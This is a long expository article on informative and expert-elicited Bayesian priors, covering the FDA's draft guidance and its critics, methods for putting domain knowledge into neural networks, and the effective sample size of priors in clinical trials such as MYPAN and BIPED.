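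A company that wants to use an informative prior should first review all the relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug might not work. It should decide in advance how it will choose which studies to include, explain why it left any out, and show that it didn't select only the favourable ones. The FDA prefers individual patient records to published summaries, because analysts can use the records to adjust for differences between the old and new patients. It also considers randomised comparisons safer to borrow from than a group of past patients who all received the same treatment.

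One of the FDA's examples is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections. The main analysis of its final trial included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022. For the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin, supporting analyses used data from adult trials to help estimate the effects in children. Reviewers accepted this because the disease is similar in adults and children, though it progresses differently in children.

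Expert opinion has a limited place in this process. The FDA lists expert guidelines and consensus opinions among the possible sources for a prior, but warns that sources other than trials designed to support regulatory decisions may need additional work to show that they are reliable enough. It also says that a formal elicitation exercise may help to decide how much to borrow from earlier data, so experts could help set α in the example above. The FDA says the company should consult it before running such an exercise and specify the procedure in advance.

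Borrowing can greatly increase the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work. Suppose a trial in adults found a benefit two standard errors above zero, and a trial in children will be equally precise. The company will claim success if the combined analysis gives at least a 97.5% chance of benefit. If the drug does nothing for children, it would still pass 22% of the time when the adult results get full weight, and 8% when they get half weight. With a flat prior and no borrowing, it would pass 2.5% of the time. The FDA expects adult evidence to be discounted substantially in many paediatric trials, since it could otherwise decide the result by itself.

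Regulators usually require this false-positive rate to be no more than 2.5%, but the FDA would no longer insist on that limit for trials with informative priors. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a comment published in JAMA in March 2026, call this a major break from the past. They see the logic of it, because the false-positive rate is calculated by assuming that the drug has no effect, which the prior information may already make unlikely. This reasoning depends on the quality of the prior. If the evidence from adults is misleading for children, the 22% is a real risk.

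### Information or belief

Gelman and colleagues prefer the FDA's description of a prior as information from before the study to the usual one, a subjective belief. Under the FDA's description, a company has to defend its prior by pointing to a source that others can examine, because a sincere belief can still be wrong. Gelman and colleagues ask for a clearly stated prior and a report that lets readers assess its influence on the result. They also want the likelihood scrutinized in the same way, since it can be just as wrong.

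Others see more danger in the guidance. Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, told Undark (*Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, 2026) that it may let researchers massage their data towards a result they want. A slide from one of his talks reads, "Bayesian statistics is wonderful, until other people start doing it". García-Pérez (2019) makes the harshest form of the complaint in *Bayesian Estimation with Informative Priors is Indistinguishable from Data Falsification*. The comparison has some mathematical basis, since a Beta(6, 14) prior has the same effect as adding 20 patients who don't exist. But unlike someone who falsifies data, an honest Bayesian reports the invented patients, so readers can redo the analysis without them.

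Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, responds to the FDA's support for Bayesian methods by proposing safety rules. Informative priors should rest on published empirical research instead of "singular expert opinions". They should also contain a realistic amount of information given the actual background data, even if the available experts already judge them realistic. Oke also wants every report to include an analysis without informative priors, and treats Bayesian analysis as a supplement to conventional methods, not a replacement.

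Oke suggests translating the prior into equivalent data and examining the source of those data as critically as the study itself. The translation is easy for a Beta prior. For a drug's effect relative to placebo, the equivalent data can be a large trial in which remission is rare. The variance of the log-odds ratio is then about 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of remissions in the two groups. The Crohn's specialists' prior for vedolizumab had a standard deviation of 0.64, or a variance of 0.41, which matches about five remissions in each group. A critic can then ask whether the specialists had seen that much relevant evidence.

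Oke's rules would make an elicited prior easier to challenge, which few advocates of elicitation would object to. *bayprior* includes structured elicitation as a documented, reproducible way to derive a prior for the FDA. But a company can document an opinion thoroughly without having good evidence for it, so documentation meets only part of Oke's demand.

### The elicitors' replies

Published research can also be a poor basis for a prior. *Auditing a Poor Audit of Elderly Priming* (2026) discusses research on whether subtle cues, such as words associated with old age, change people's behaviour. A meta-analysis of 351 studies concluded that such effects were detectable. Another group of researchers examined 70 close replications of 49 findings and found that the effect was smaller than the original in 94% of them. Only 17% found a significant effect in the predicted direction, and the pooled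 effect was essentially zero in the 52 replications in which no original author took part. A prior based on the older literature would have been narrow and probably centred on too large an effect.

Selective publication can produce this pattern even if every study is honest. Suppose a treatment's true effect is one standard error, and journals publish only significant positive results. The published effects will average about 2.5 standard errors. Adding more published studies narrows the prior but doesn't correct its centre. CHANCE's *Letter to the Editor* points out that the available data cannot solve the problem of missing results without priors. Analysts have to try a range of assumptions about what is missing or use an informative prior for it.

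An expert may know about unpublished failed studies, or doubt a result because the laboratory has a poor record. But experts mostly learn from the same literature, so they may repeat its exaggerations. Their judgement improves on the literature only if they correct for its bias by roughly the right amount, and the priming example doesn't show that they would.

The case for elicitation is stronger when there are few or no suitable earlier studies, as with some of the drugs in the Crohn's workshop. Gelman and colleagues list other sources of information, such as evidence from related populations and models of how a treatment works, but someone still has to judge how relevant they are. The specialists' prior for remission on placebo counts as about 10 patients, so in a trial with 20 patients on placebo it would get a third of the weight, compared with about 5% for the Jeffreys prior. The specialists'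 prior would therefore give a more precise estimate, but the estimate would be better only if the specialists had learned something true about these patients from experience.

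## The case for putting expert knowledge into neural networks

Some researchers think modelers don't have to choose between experts and data. Even Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge and large-scale learning need not conflict. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) suggest that the two often seem to conflict because of how researchers usually build models. Bayesian models usually combine strong assumptions with rigid representations, such as formulas or diagrams, while neural networks combine weak assumptions with flexible representations. McCoy and Griffiths argue that these pairings are historical habits, and that a network with strong assumptions could learn from few examples and still cope with messy data.

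No expert could supply a prior on a neural network's weights, though asking for one is the obvious way to build expert knowledge into the network.

### Why an expert can't give a prior for a weight

As Mikkola and colleagues point out, the mass of a star has meaning outside any statistical model. Some parameters have meaning only inside their model, and network weights are an extreme case. Suppose a network estimates a patient's risk using two hidden units, A and B. If a programmer swaps all of A's connections with B's, every weight on those connections may change, but the network still computes exactly the same function. The most common type of unit outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it also makes no difference to the function.

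A small network with 100 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and one output has 6,530 connection weights. Reordering its hidden units gives about 10^97 equivalent settings of those weights, all of which make the same predictions. An expert who said that a particular weight was probably about 0.4 would be making a claim about how the units are labelled rather than about patients.

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of one best setting. According to Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, the usual prior is a separate normal distribution for each weight, centred on zero, and researchers use it mainly because it makes the calculations manageable. The most probable weights under this prior are those that minimise

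−log p(data | w) + Σ w² / (2σ²)

where w stands for the weights and σ is the prior's standard deviation. The second term penalises large weights whatever the subject. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this correspondence between priors and penalties in general terms, and it is useful later on.

Asking about one weight at a time would also fail because it would miss the correlations between weights. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) fitted distributions over weights to various beliefs about a network's output, and getting these correlations right mattered more than matching the exact shape of each distribution.

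### Priors on what the network computes

Researchers get round this much as predictive elicitation does, by asking about outputs. An expert who can't interpret a weight may still have a good idea of how much of the variation in an outcome the inputs could possibly explain. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, turn this idea into a prior using

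proportion explained = Var(f) / (Var(f) + σ_ε²)

Var(f) is the variance of the network's outputs across the dataset, and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise that no input can predict. A Beta distribution represents the expert's belief about the proportion. Software then adjusts the scale of the weights until the proportions simulated from the prior match that distribution.

A modest change in the scale can greatly change what the prior implies. By Cui and colleagues' formula, doubling the typical size of the weights in all three layers of the network above multiplies the variance of its outputs by 64. A prior that implied the inputs explain 20% of the variation would then imply they explain 94%. In genetics, where a single gene may explain 1% of the variation in a trait, such a prior would make the network more likely to treat noise as signal.

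Cui and colleagues also let the expert say how many inputs matter. The standard method includes each input independently with a fixed probability. With 400 inputs and a probability of 5%, this implies about 20 relevant inputs, give or take 4. Their prior can express a vaguer belief, such as "anything up to 30", which the standard method can't. It also makes irrelevant inputs less likely to be included once the relevant ones are.

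In a test using a linear model with 20 real signals among 400, the new prior was no better than the standard one when there was little noise. It was clearly more accurate when there was a lot of noise, even though the researchers had given the standard prior the exact proportion of real signals. Cui and colleagues also report better predictions from neural networks on several public datasets and in a genetics application. For some of these tests they added 100 irrelevant inputs, so they knew how many to ignore more reliably than a geneticist would.

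Other methods describe the shape of the function. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves, in which the outputs at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. One common version gives the outputs at inputs x and x′ a correlation of

exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the curve can change. If x is age and ℓ is 10 years, the risks at 50 and 55 have a correlation of 0.88, while those at 50 and 80 are almost unrelated. A doctor could judge whether that is reasonable. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) trains networks under priors like this, which can also express beliefs about periodic patterns, and reports better results where such knowledge was available.

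Translating a belief about curves back into weights is still difficult. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) addresses this by adjusting the activation functions of the network's units as well as its weights.

### Rules as penalties

Often an expert knows a rule that predictions should obey, such as a law of physics. A programmer can add the rule to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Sam and colleagues write this as

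(1/n) Σ ℓ(h, x_i, y_i) + λ × (1/k) Σ φ(h, x′_j)

The first term is the network's average error on n examples with known outcomes, where h is the network, x_i an input and y_i its outcome. In the second term, φ measures how badly the network breaks the rule on each of k further examples, and λ sets the term's weight. The second term doesn't require known outcomes, so a hospital could use it with undiagnosed patients.

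One of their examples concerns intensive-care patients who may need treatment for low blood pressure. The clinical rule is to treat anyone with high lactate and low bicarbonate, or with high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output. For these patients φ is one minus the network's output, so an output of 0.6 gives a φ of 0.4. For everyone else φ is zero. Another example is a double pendulum with friction, whose energy can only fall. There φ is the amount by which the predicted next state has more energy than the current one.

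Sam and colleagues then convert the penalty into a prior:

p(w | φ) ∝ p(w) × ∏ exp(−φ(h_w, x′_j)² / (2τ²))

The prior gives lower probability to weights that make the network break the rule, and a smaller τ makes the prior stricter. Learning the prior takes some computation, but other researchers can then reuse it, even in a network of a different size. For example, one hospital could use a prior learned from another's clinical rules without seeing those rules.

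They compared this prior with the usual one on three tasks. The third task was to recognise handwritten digits with a misleading patch in the background, and the expert knowledge was that the background is irrelevant. The ± figures are standard errors over five runs.

| Task and measure | Usual prior | Knowledge prior | Rule-breaking, usual | Rule-breaking, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (accuracy, higher is better) | 76.4% ± 0.7 | 78.2% ± 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
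| Intensive care (AUC, higher is better) | 0.6981 ± 0.0003 | 0.6983 ± 0.0001 | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum (error, lower is better) | 0.0036 ± 0.0001 | 0.0041 ± 0.0007 | 0.0319 | 0.0025 |

Expert knowledge convincingly improved accuracy only for the digits. Sam and colleagues suggest that the clinical rule overlaps with what the network learns from the known outcomes. For the pendulum, 18,000 labelled examples were enough for good predictions. Adding expert knowledge made those predictions much more consistent with the physics but no more accurate, which may still be worthwhile if someone has to rely on the network in unfamiliar conditions.

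### Passing on a bias through invented tasks

Some knowledge is hard to write as a rule for individual predictions. McCoy and Griffiths wanted to give a network a general preference for simple grammars, which could help explain how children learn a language from so little evidence. A Bayesian model with that preference already existed, but it was too slow to use on real language. They transferred the preference in three steps:

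1. The Bayesian model's prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages with shorter definitions have higher prior probability.
2. A program draws thousands of languages from this prior and generates strings from each.
3. For each language, the program copies the network, trains the copy on some of the strings and tests it on others. It then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have learned that language better.

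TabPFN also learns from invented datasets, but its weights then stay fixed, whereas this network goes on to train on each new language.

McCoy and Griffiths transferred a Bayesian model's preference to a neural network, then tested the network on 56 formal languages that it hadn't seen, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model to do equally well, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. The network with the transferred preference took at most two and a half minutes per language, but the Bayesian model took between a minute and a week.

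They then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training data | Network size | Ordinary network | With transferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Large | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | Large | 23.4 | 22.7 |
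| One thirty-second | Small | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The advantage was tiny with all the data and largest for a small network with little data, as one would expect from a prior. But large networks with very little data hardly benefited. McCoy and Griffiths think a large network needs a fair amount of English to adapt a preference it learned from artificial languages with at most ten symbols.

Other researchers dispute that the network had absorbed a prior. If it had, preparing it on a single language should have been disastrous, because all the prior probability would have been on that language. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tried this in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* and found that one well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't count. They conclude that the preparation gives the network useful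 mechanisms, such as counters, and no preference for simplicity. Hu, Petty and colleagues similarly propose in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that preparing a network on a formal language helps it learn a real one only if the network's design can handle the formal language and words depend on each other in similar ways in both languages.

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that the method only chooses a starting point. In the cases Well and colleagues examined, McCoy and Griffiths had let the network go through its training strings only 6 to 15 times. When Well and colleagues increased this to about 55, the network increasingly memorised those strings and got worse at predicting new ones. A Bayesian learner's prior would normally prevent this.

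They also tested the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. After 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 As, the network scored perfectly on McCoy and Griffiths' measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it could tell where a string should end only if the string had no more than 38 As, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule, which works for any number of As.

As with pretraining, the starting weights act like the centre of a prior, but the Bayesian model doesn't set the prior's scale, which depends on how long someone trains the network. The network does need fewer examples on short strings, which is enough for some purposes. But a critic who inspected the Bayesian model's prior would learn little about the assumptions now built into the network. The evidence for English is weaker. Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid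 language learning?*, concludes that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English, and a perplexity difference of 0.08 on the full dataset is weak evidence against that conclusion.

### Cirrhosis in 19 patients

Researchers hope all these methods will make neural networks usable where data are very scarce. In *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026) trained a small network to recognise cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, from the MRI scans of only 19 patients. They added clinical knowledge in three ways.

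The first method, knowledge-based feature selection, uses clinical knowledge to choose which measurements the network receives. The alternative was radiomics, in which software calculates many numbers describing the shapes and textures in a scan. The second method, a logic-based loss, penalizes the network for breaking clinical rules. The third, adversarial training, uses those rules to alter the training examples in ways likely to make the network fail, then trains it on the altered versions.

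Choosing the measurements helped consistently. The other two methods brought small gains that varied widely across folds, the different ways of dividing the patients into training and test groups.

It makes sense that feature selection helped most. If software calculates 1,000 measurements that have nothing to do with cirrhosis, about 10 of them will differ between the two groups by chance at the 1% significance level. With data from only 19 patients, a network can't distinguish these from the real signs, but a clinician can exclude most of them in advance.

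However, 19 patients are too few to show much about how well any of this works. If a network classified 15 of them correctly, its accuracy would be 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 94%. A second network that got 17 right would have an interval from 67% to 99%. With five folds, each test group would have about four patients, so one changed diagnosis would move that group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. And because every fold reuses the same 19 people, even a consistent improvement might not carry over to another hospital. The study makes it plausible that clinical knowledge can help where conventional deep learning isn't feasible, but it is too small to show how much.

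### How much weight the knowledge should get

A doctor can say how sure she is of a response rate, but not what λ should be, because λ doesn't correspond to anything she knows about patients. Analysts usually choose such settings by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out examples, but this requires setting aside data that are already scarce.

Unlike the doctor's Beta(6, 14) prior, the penalty also does not fade as labelled data accumulate if λ is fixed. Both terms of the objective are averages, so the rule has the same influence with 20 labelled patients as with 20,000. For the penalty to fade like the prior, λ would have to be inversely proportional to the number of labelled patients. Sam and colleagues' prior has a different problem. It multiplies one factor for each unlabelled example, so doubling the number of unlabelled patients roughly doubles the strength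 of the rule, although the clinicians know no more than before. Sam and colleagues therefore add another setting to control the balance, and this setting also needs tuning.

*Augmenting Neural Networks with Priors on Function Values* (Nisonoff, Wang and Listgarten, 2022) offers a partial solution. Its method relies on prior beliefs about the output where the network's predictions are uncertain, typically far from the training data, and on the network where its predictions are more certain. Bayes' rule would combine two estimates in the same way, but the method works only if the uncertainties assigned to the prior and the network are both about right.

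A network might also provide an estimate of the expert's uncertainty. *Eliciting Expert Uncertainty from Decision Making* (Falconer, 2024) extended the parole-board method to images by training a network on pathologists' diagnoses. The network randomly switches off some of its units each time it processes an image, and the spread of its outputs for the same image serves as the uncertainty. That spread may not reflect how sure the pathologists were, and the parole-board priors had the same problem.

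### When the knowledge is wrong

Sam and colleagues warn that a bad prior can push a network towards poor weights. For example, if someone pushes the pendulum, its energy rises, and a network trained to treat rising energy as an error will predict the wrong motion. The value of φ could still be low, because it measures only how closely the predictions follow the rule.

An analyst can check a prior on a single response rate for conflict with the data, but such a conflict can go unnoticed in a flexible network. The network may fit the labelled patients closely and follow a mistaken rule everywhere else, so both terms of the objective are small despite the conflict. The best check is to apply the rule to the known outcomes and count how often they contradict it. This requires labelled patients to whom the rule applies, and a study of 19 people may include only a few.

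## How many observations an elicited prior is worth

The doctor's Beta(6, 14) prior counts as 20 patients, but the number of patients whose data it actually replaces depends on how far off her best guess is. To find that number, an analyst has to compare the error of an estimate that uses the prior with the error of one that uses only the data.

### When a wrong prior still helps

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average effect of a drug. Each patient's result equals the true average plus random noise with variance σ². An expert supplies a normal prior with standard deviation τ, and its centre misses the true average by δ. After n patients, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the average of the data. The weight on the prior's centre is

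w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

The prior shifts the estimate by wδ. This is its bias, and it would be the same if someone repeated the study with new patients. The average of the data would differ each time, which gives the estimate a variance of (1−w)²σ²/n. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

w²δ² + (1−w)²σ²/n

Without the prior, the expected squared error is σ²/n. So the prior adds bias and removes variance, and it helps if

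w²δ² ≤ [1 − (1−w)²] × σ²/n

The expression in square brackets equals w(2−w). Dividing both sides by w² gives δ² ≤ (2/w − 1)σ²/n, and substituting the formula for w turns this into δ² ≤ σ²/n + 2τ². Rearranged, the rule is

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

Zou and Liu describe this rule as a classical result and use it to study priors from language models. If the expert's error is less than about 1.4 times her stated standard deviation, the left side is negative and the prior helps at every sample size. If her error is larger, the prior helps only until n reaches σ²/(δ² − 2τ²).

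For example, let σ be 1 and τ be 0.2, so the prior has an effective sample size of σ²/τ², or 25. The prior never hurts if δ is below about 0.28. If δ is 0.3, it helps up to 100 observations, and if δ is 0.5, only up to 5. The table shows how many extra observations an analyst without the prior would need to do equally well.

| Error in the prior's centre (δ) | With 5 observations | With 25 | With 100 |
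|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 75 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −11 | −39 |

The prior is worth exactly its effective sample size when the expert's error equals her stated standard deviation, and more when her error is smaller. If she is off by 0.5, using her prior with 100 observations loses as much accuracy as discarding 39 of them. The loss levels off at about 106 observations as the study grows, which hardly matters in a study of 10,000.

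The same reasoning applies to the doctor's response rate. Her prior helps at every sample size if the true rate is between about 0.18 and 0.45. If the true rate is 0.6, it helps only for the first three patients.

An analyst can't know δ beforehand without also knowing the true value, but can allow for a larger error by widening the prior. Doubling τ to 0.4 makes the prior safe for errors up to about 0.57, but cuts its effective sample size from 25 to about 6. Over many studies, the prior's average benefit depends on whether experts' errors are typically about as large as they say. If their squared errors average four times τ², the original prior, with τ = 0.2, does harm on average beyond 12 observations.

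### A trial with 11 children

The MYPAN trial used an elicited prior because the disease it studied, polyarteritis nodosa, is too rare for a conventional trial to be practical. This severe inflammation of the blood vessels affects about one child in a million. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer, so doctors would prefer a newer drug, mycophenolate mofetil, unless its remission rate was more than 10 percentage points lower. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, calculated that a conventional trial would need 513 children per drug, which would take well over 30 years to recruit. They planned instead to recruit 40 children in total over four years.

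Fifteen specialists met for two days. They first practised by stating a prior for the share of pink blocks in a jar of pink and black ones, then watching it change as volunteers drew samples. For remission within six months on cyclophosphamide, they agreed on a Beta(3.6, 2.1) prior, which is worth data from 5 patients. Their prior for the log-odds ratio between the drugs was normal, with a mean of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It is worth data from 39 patients on each drug, or 78 in total, nearly twice the size of the planned trial. The specialists had already made this prior less certain after seeing its effective sample size.

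On the second day, the specialists considered MYCYC, an unpublished trial of the same two drugs in 132 adults and 8 children with a related disease. Before seeing its results, they judged how similar the remission rates in the two diseases were likely to be. The organisers then revealed that 52 of 70 patients had gone into remission on cyclophosphamide and 51 of 70 on mycophenolate. Because the specialists were unsure how relevant these patients were, the results added only as much information as 12 patients would have to the prior for cyclophosphamide, and as much as 9 patients per drug would have to the prior for the comparison between the drugs.

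| Stage | Cyclophosphamide: remission (90% interval) | Mycophenolate: remission (90% interval) | Effective sample size: cyclophosphamide rate | Effective sample size: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 70% (30 to 91) | 65% (21 to 90) | 5 | 39 per drug |
| With MYCYC | 74% (51 to 86) | 71% (45 to 85) | 17 | 48 per drug |
| After MYPAN | 75% (57 to 86) | 71% (51 to 83) | | |

The discount was itself an expert judgement. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* shows that if the specialists had been almost completely unsure about MYCYC's relevance, the effective sample sizes would have stayed at about 5 and 40. The prior used MYCYC remission rates of 73% on mycophenolate and 74% on cyclophosphamide, but a later review, *Update in the Management of ANCA-Associated Vasculitis*, gives 67% and 61%. The two analyses may have defined remission differently.

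The MYPAN trial recruited 11 children instead of the planned 40. *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa* reports that 4 of 6 children went into remission on mycophenolate and 4 of 5 on cyclophosphamide. The final estimates were almost the same as those made before the trial. Measured by effective sample size, the prior supplied about 90% of the information about how the drugs compare.

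The crossover rule suggests that using a prior was still sensible. If the true remission rate on cyclophosphamide is 70%, then with five or six children per drug, the specialists' original prior for the comparison would reduce the expected error unless the true rate on mycophenolate was below about 28% or above about 89%. But data from so few children give such a poor estimate that almost any reasonable prior improves on it, including a weakly informative one that doesn't require a two-day meeting.

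The small trial also gave little protection against a mistaken prior. The designers planned to recommend mycophenolate if there was at least an 80% chance that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than cyclophosphamide. Under the prior, this chance was already 77%. If the true rates had been 60% on mycophenolate and 70% on cyclophosphamide, a 40-child trial would still have led to a recommendation for mycophenolate 29% of the time. The designers call their approach a "last resort" and say that a small Bayesian trial can't give comparable confidence when a definitive answer needs hundreds of patients.

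### Saving 400 infants

BIPED, a large trial in a common disease, used an elicited prior to reduce the number of patients it needed. The disease is bronchiolitis, a viral lung infection that is a leading reason for admitting infants to hospital. The trial tests whether epinephrine and dexamethasone together keep more infants out of hospital for the next seven days than a placebo does.

For *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* (2022), Lan, Plint and colleagues invited 25 emergency paediatricians to online workshops, and 15 from Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand took part. Each workshop lasted 90 minutes and followed about 90 minutes of reading. The doctors read about a typical infant and imagined 100 similar infants. For each treatment, they gave the lowest and highest plausible numbers of admissions before their best guess,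 so that the guess wouldn't anchor the range. Software fitted a Beta distribution to each doctor's answers. After discussing their differences, the doctors answered again, and the group became less certain about the size of the benefit. The organisers then averaged the 15 distributions for each treatment. The doctors disagreed so much that the averages had several peaks.

Lan and colleagues chose the smallest trial in which the 95% interval for the difference in admission rates would, on average, be less than 9 percentage points wide. This required 410 infants per group with the elicited prior and 610 with a uniform prior, so the elicited prior reduced the planned trial by 400 infants, or a third. The final target was 864 infants in total, which allowed for 5% of families to drop out. Eliciting the prior took about three hours of each doctor's time.

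However, part of the saving may come from the admission rates used in each calculation, so the doctors' opinions may have been worth fewer than 200 infants per group. A study can estimate a rate more precisely when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, so the required size depends on the rates planners expect. With the data alone, a 9-point interval requires about 340 infants per group if 10% are admitted to hospital, and about 860 if 35% are. The calculation with the uniform prior averaged over every possible admission rate, while the other averaged over the rates the doctors considered likely.

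In CanBEST, an earlier trial of the same treatment, about 17% of infants on the two drugs and 26% on placebo were hospitalized, according to figures in *The probability of reducing hospitalization rates for bronchiolitis with epinephrine and dexamethasone* (Dong, Klassen and colleagues, 2025). If the real rates are similar, data from 410 infants per group would give an interval about 11 percentage points wide without the prior.

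Lan and colleagues also treated the two admission rates as independent, which they acknowledge may be wrong. If the doctors' beliefs about the two rates were linked, this assumption makes the prior for the difference too wide, so in this respect the calculation may understate what the doctors knew.

*A randomised controlled trial comparing epinephrine and dexamethasone to placebo* (Heath, Rios and colleagues, 2025) is an analysis plan that also uses the elicited prior in the main analysis. The trial will declare the drugs better than placebo if the probability that they are better exceeds 99%. In simulations, this rule gave a false positive 4.1% of the time when 35% of infants were admitted to hospital, and it detected a true difference of 8 percentage points 81% of the time. CenterWatch's *Bronchiolitis in Infants Placebo Versus Epinephrine and Dexamethasone Study* listed the trial as completed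 in July 2025. The trial has more than 800 infants, so its result should be precise enough to estimate roughly how far off the 15 doctors were. MYPAN, with 11 children, was too small for this.

### When the data contradict the prior

Nobody can know δ in advance, but the data give some information about it. The usual check for prior-data conflict is to calculate how probable the results were under the prior. Before her trial, the doctor's Beta(6, 14) prior gave only a 3.5% chance of 12 or more responses in 20 patients. A result this unlikely suggests her prior may be wrong, though it could also be chance.

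Dong and colleagues reanalysed the CanBEST trial with several invented priors for different attitudes to the treatment, and showed how much a confident prior can change a trial's conclusion. With almost no prior information, the drugs multiplied the risk of admission by an estimated 0.66 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.96). A strongly sceptical prior, centred on no effect and equivalent to 594 patients, outweighed the data from the roughly 400 infants in the comparison and moved the estimate to 0.86 (0.70 to 1.06). The observed effect was only about 1.7 standard deviations from what the sceptical prior predicted, so a conventional check would not have flagged a serious conflict between the prior and the data.

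A robust mixture prior reduces the expert's influence automatically when the data disagree with her. It combines her prior with a vague one:

p(θ) = q × p_expert(θ) + (1 − q) × p_vague(θ)

Here q is the probability, before the data, that the expert's prior is the right one to use. Let m_expert be the probability that her prior gave to the results that occurred, and m_vague the probability that the vague prior gave them. Bayes' rule then updates q to

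q′ = q × m_expert / [q × m_expert + (1 − q) × m_vague]

Suppose an analyst gives the doctor's prior a starting weight of 80% and a flat prior on the response rate the other 20%. The doctor's prior gave exactly 12 responses in 20 a probability of 1.8%, and the flat prior gave it 4.8%. Observing that result therefore lowers the odds in favour of the doctor's prior from 4:1 to about 1.5:1, and its weight from 80% to 61%.

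| Responses in 20 patients | Observed rate | Weight left on the doctor's prior | Estimate with her prior alone | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 86% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 61% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 14% | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The mixture gives the same estimate as the doctor's own prior when the results match her guess, but her prior has little influence when 15 patients respond. For results between these two, the estimate depends heavily on the starting weight. If the analyst had given the doctor's prior a starting weight of 50%, 12 responses would have reduced it to 28%.

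The mixture works least well in very small studies, where the prior has the most influence. If 3 of 5 patients respond, the observed rate is again 0.60, but the weight on the doctor's prior falls only from 80% to 77%. If 120 of 200 respond, the weight falls to 31%, but in a sample that large the data would dominate anyway. In a trial as small as MYPAN, a mixture would offer little protection against a moderately wrong prior. It does help in medium-sized samples, and Zou and Liu found it safer than a rule that either uses a prior in full or discards it.

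### Tests on held-out data

The most direct way to measure a prior's worth is to fit a model with and without it and compare the predictions for new cases. *Bayesian model‐averaged meta‐analysis in medicine* did this for priors based on earlier data. It used 2,406 medical comparisons set aside for testing to compare 12 combinations of priors for treatment effects and for how much those effects vary between studies. The informed combinations generally predicted better, and the combination with no information about either quantity ranked worst.

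In *Predicting the amputation risk for patients with diabetic foot ulceration*, priors from published research raised the AUC for predicting major amputations from 0.765 to 0.790. For amputations of any kind, the AUC was almost the same with and without them (0.790 and 0.793). A prior should help more with major amputations because the model had fewer of them to learn from.

Ecologists often rely on people who know an area because surveys are expensive. Aizpurua et al. (2015), in *Reconciling expert judgement and habitat suitability*, cite a project that obtained reliable information about where a tortoise species lives and how common it is by asking shepherds how often they came across one. Local knowledge may not transfer to other areas. *How useful is expert opinion for predicting the distribution of a species* tested whether models of brush-tailed rock-wallabies in Australia, built on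 experts' knowledge, apply outside the region where the experts gained it. Aizpurua et al. cite the study as an example of expertise that may be limited to the experts' own region. In the crossover rule, δ could be small in one valley and large in the next, even if the expert feels equally sure about both.

*Wrong, but useful* used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, to compare regional models of where a species lives, with and without priors. The priors came from records across the species' whole range, not from interviews with experts. Only one prior improved AUC, and it came from a model that used the unevenness of the sampling as a predictor. That improvement is hard to interpret. If people search some places more than others, the held-out records will have the same bias, so a model can score better by predicting where people looked.

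Far fewer studies test real experts' opinions. In a simulation, *Prediction models for clustered data with informative priors for the random effects* found that expert opinion about groups of patients, such as those at a new hospital, improved predictions for those groups. Even a vague opinion gave most of the improvement. The simulation used the best possible opinions, so it measures how much an expert helps when they are right.

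The food security study in South Africa tested real people's knowledge on held-out households, and adding that knowledge to the data barely improved the predictions. But the dataset was large, which is when a prior should matter least, and Eyre and colleagues asked the community only about the links between variables, not about probabilities. We therefore can't use their result to estimate how many observations a prior like the doctor's would save.

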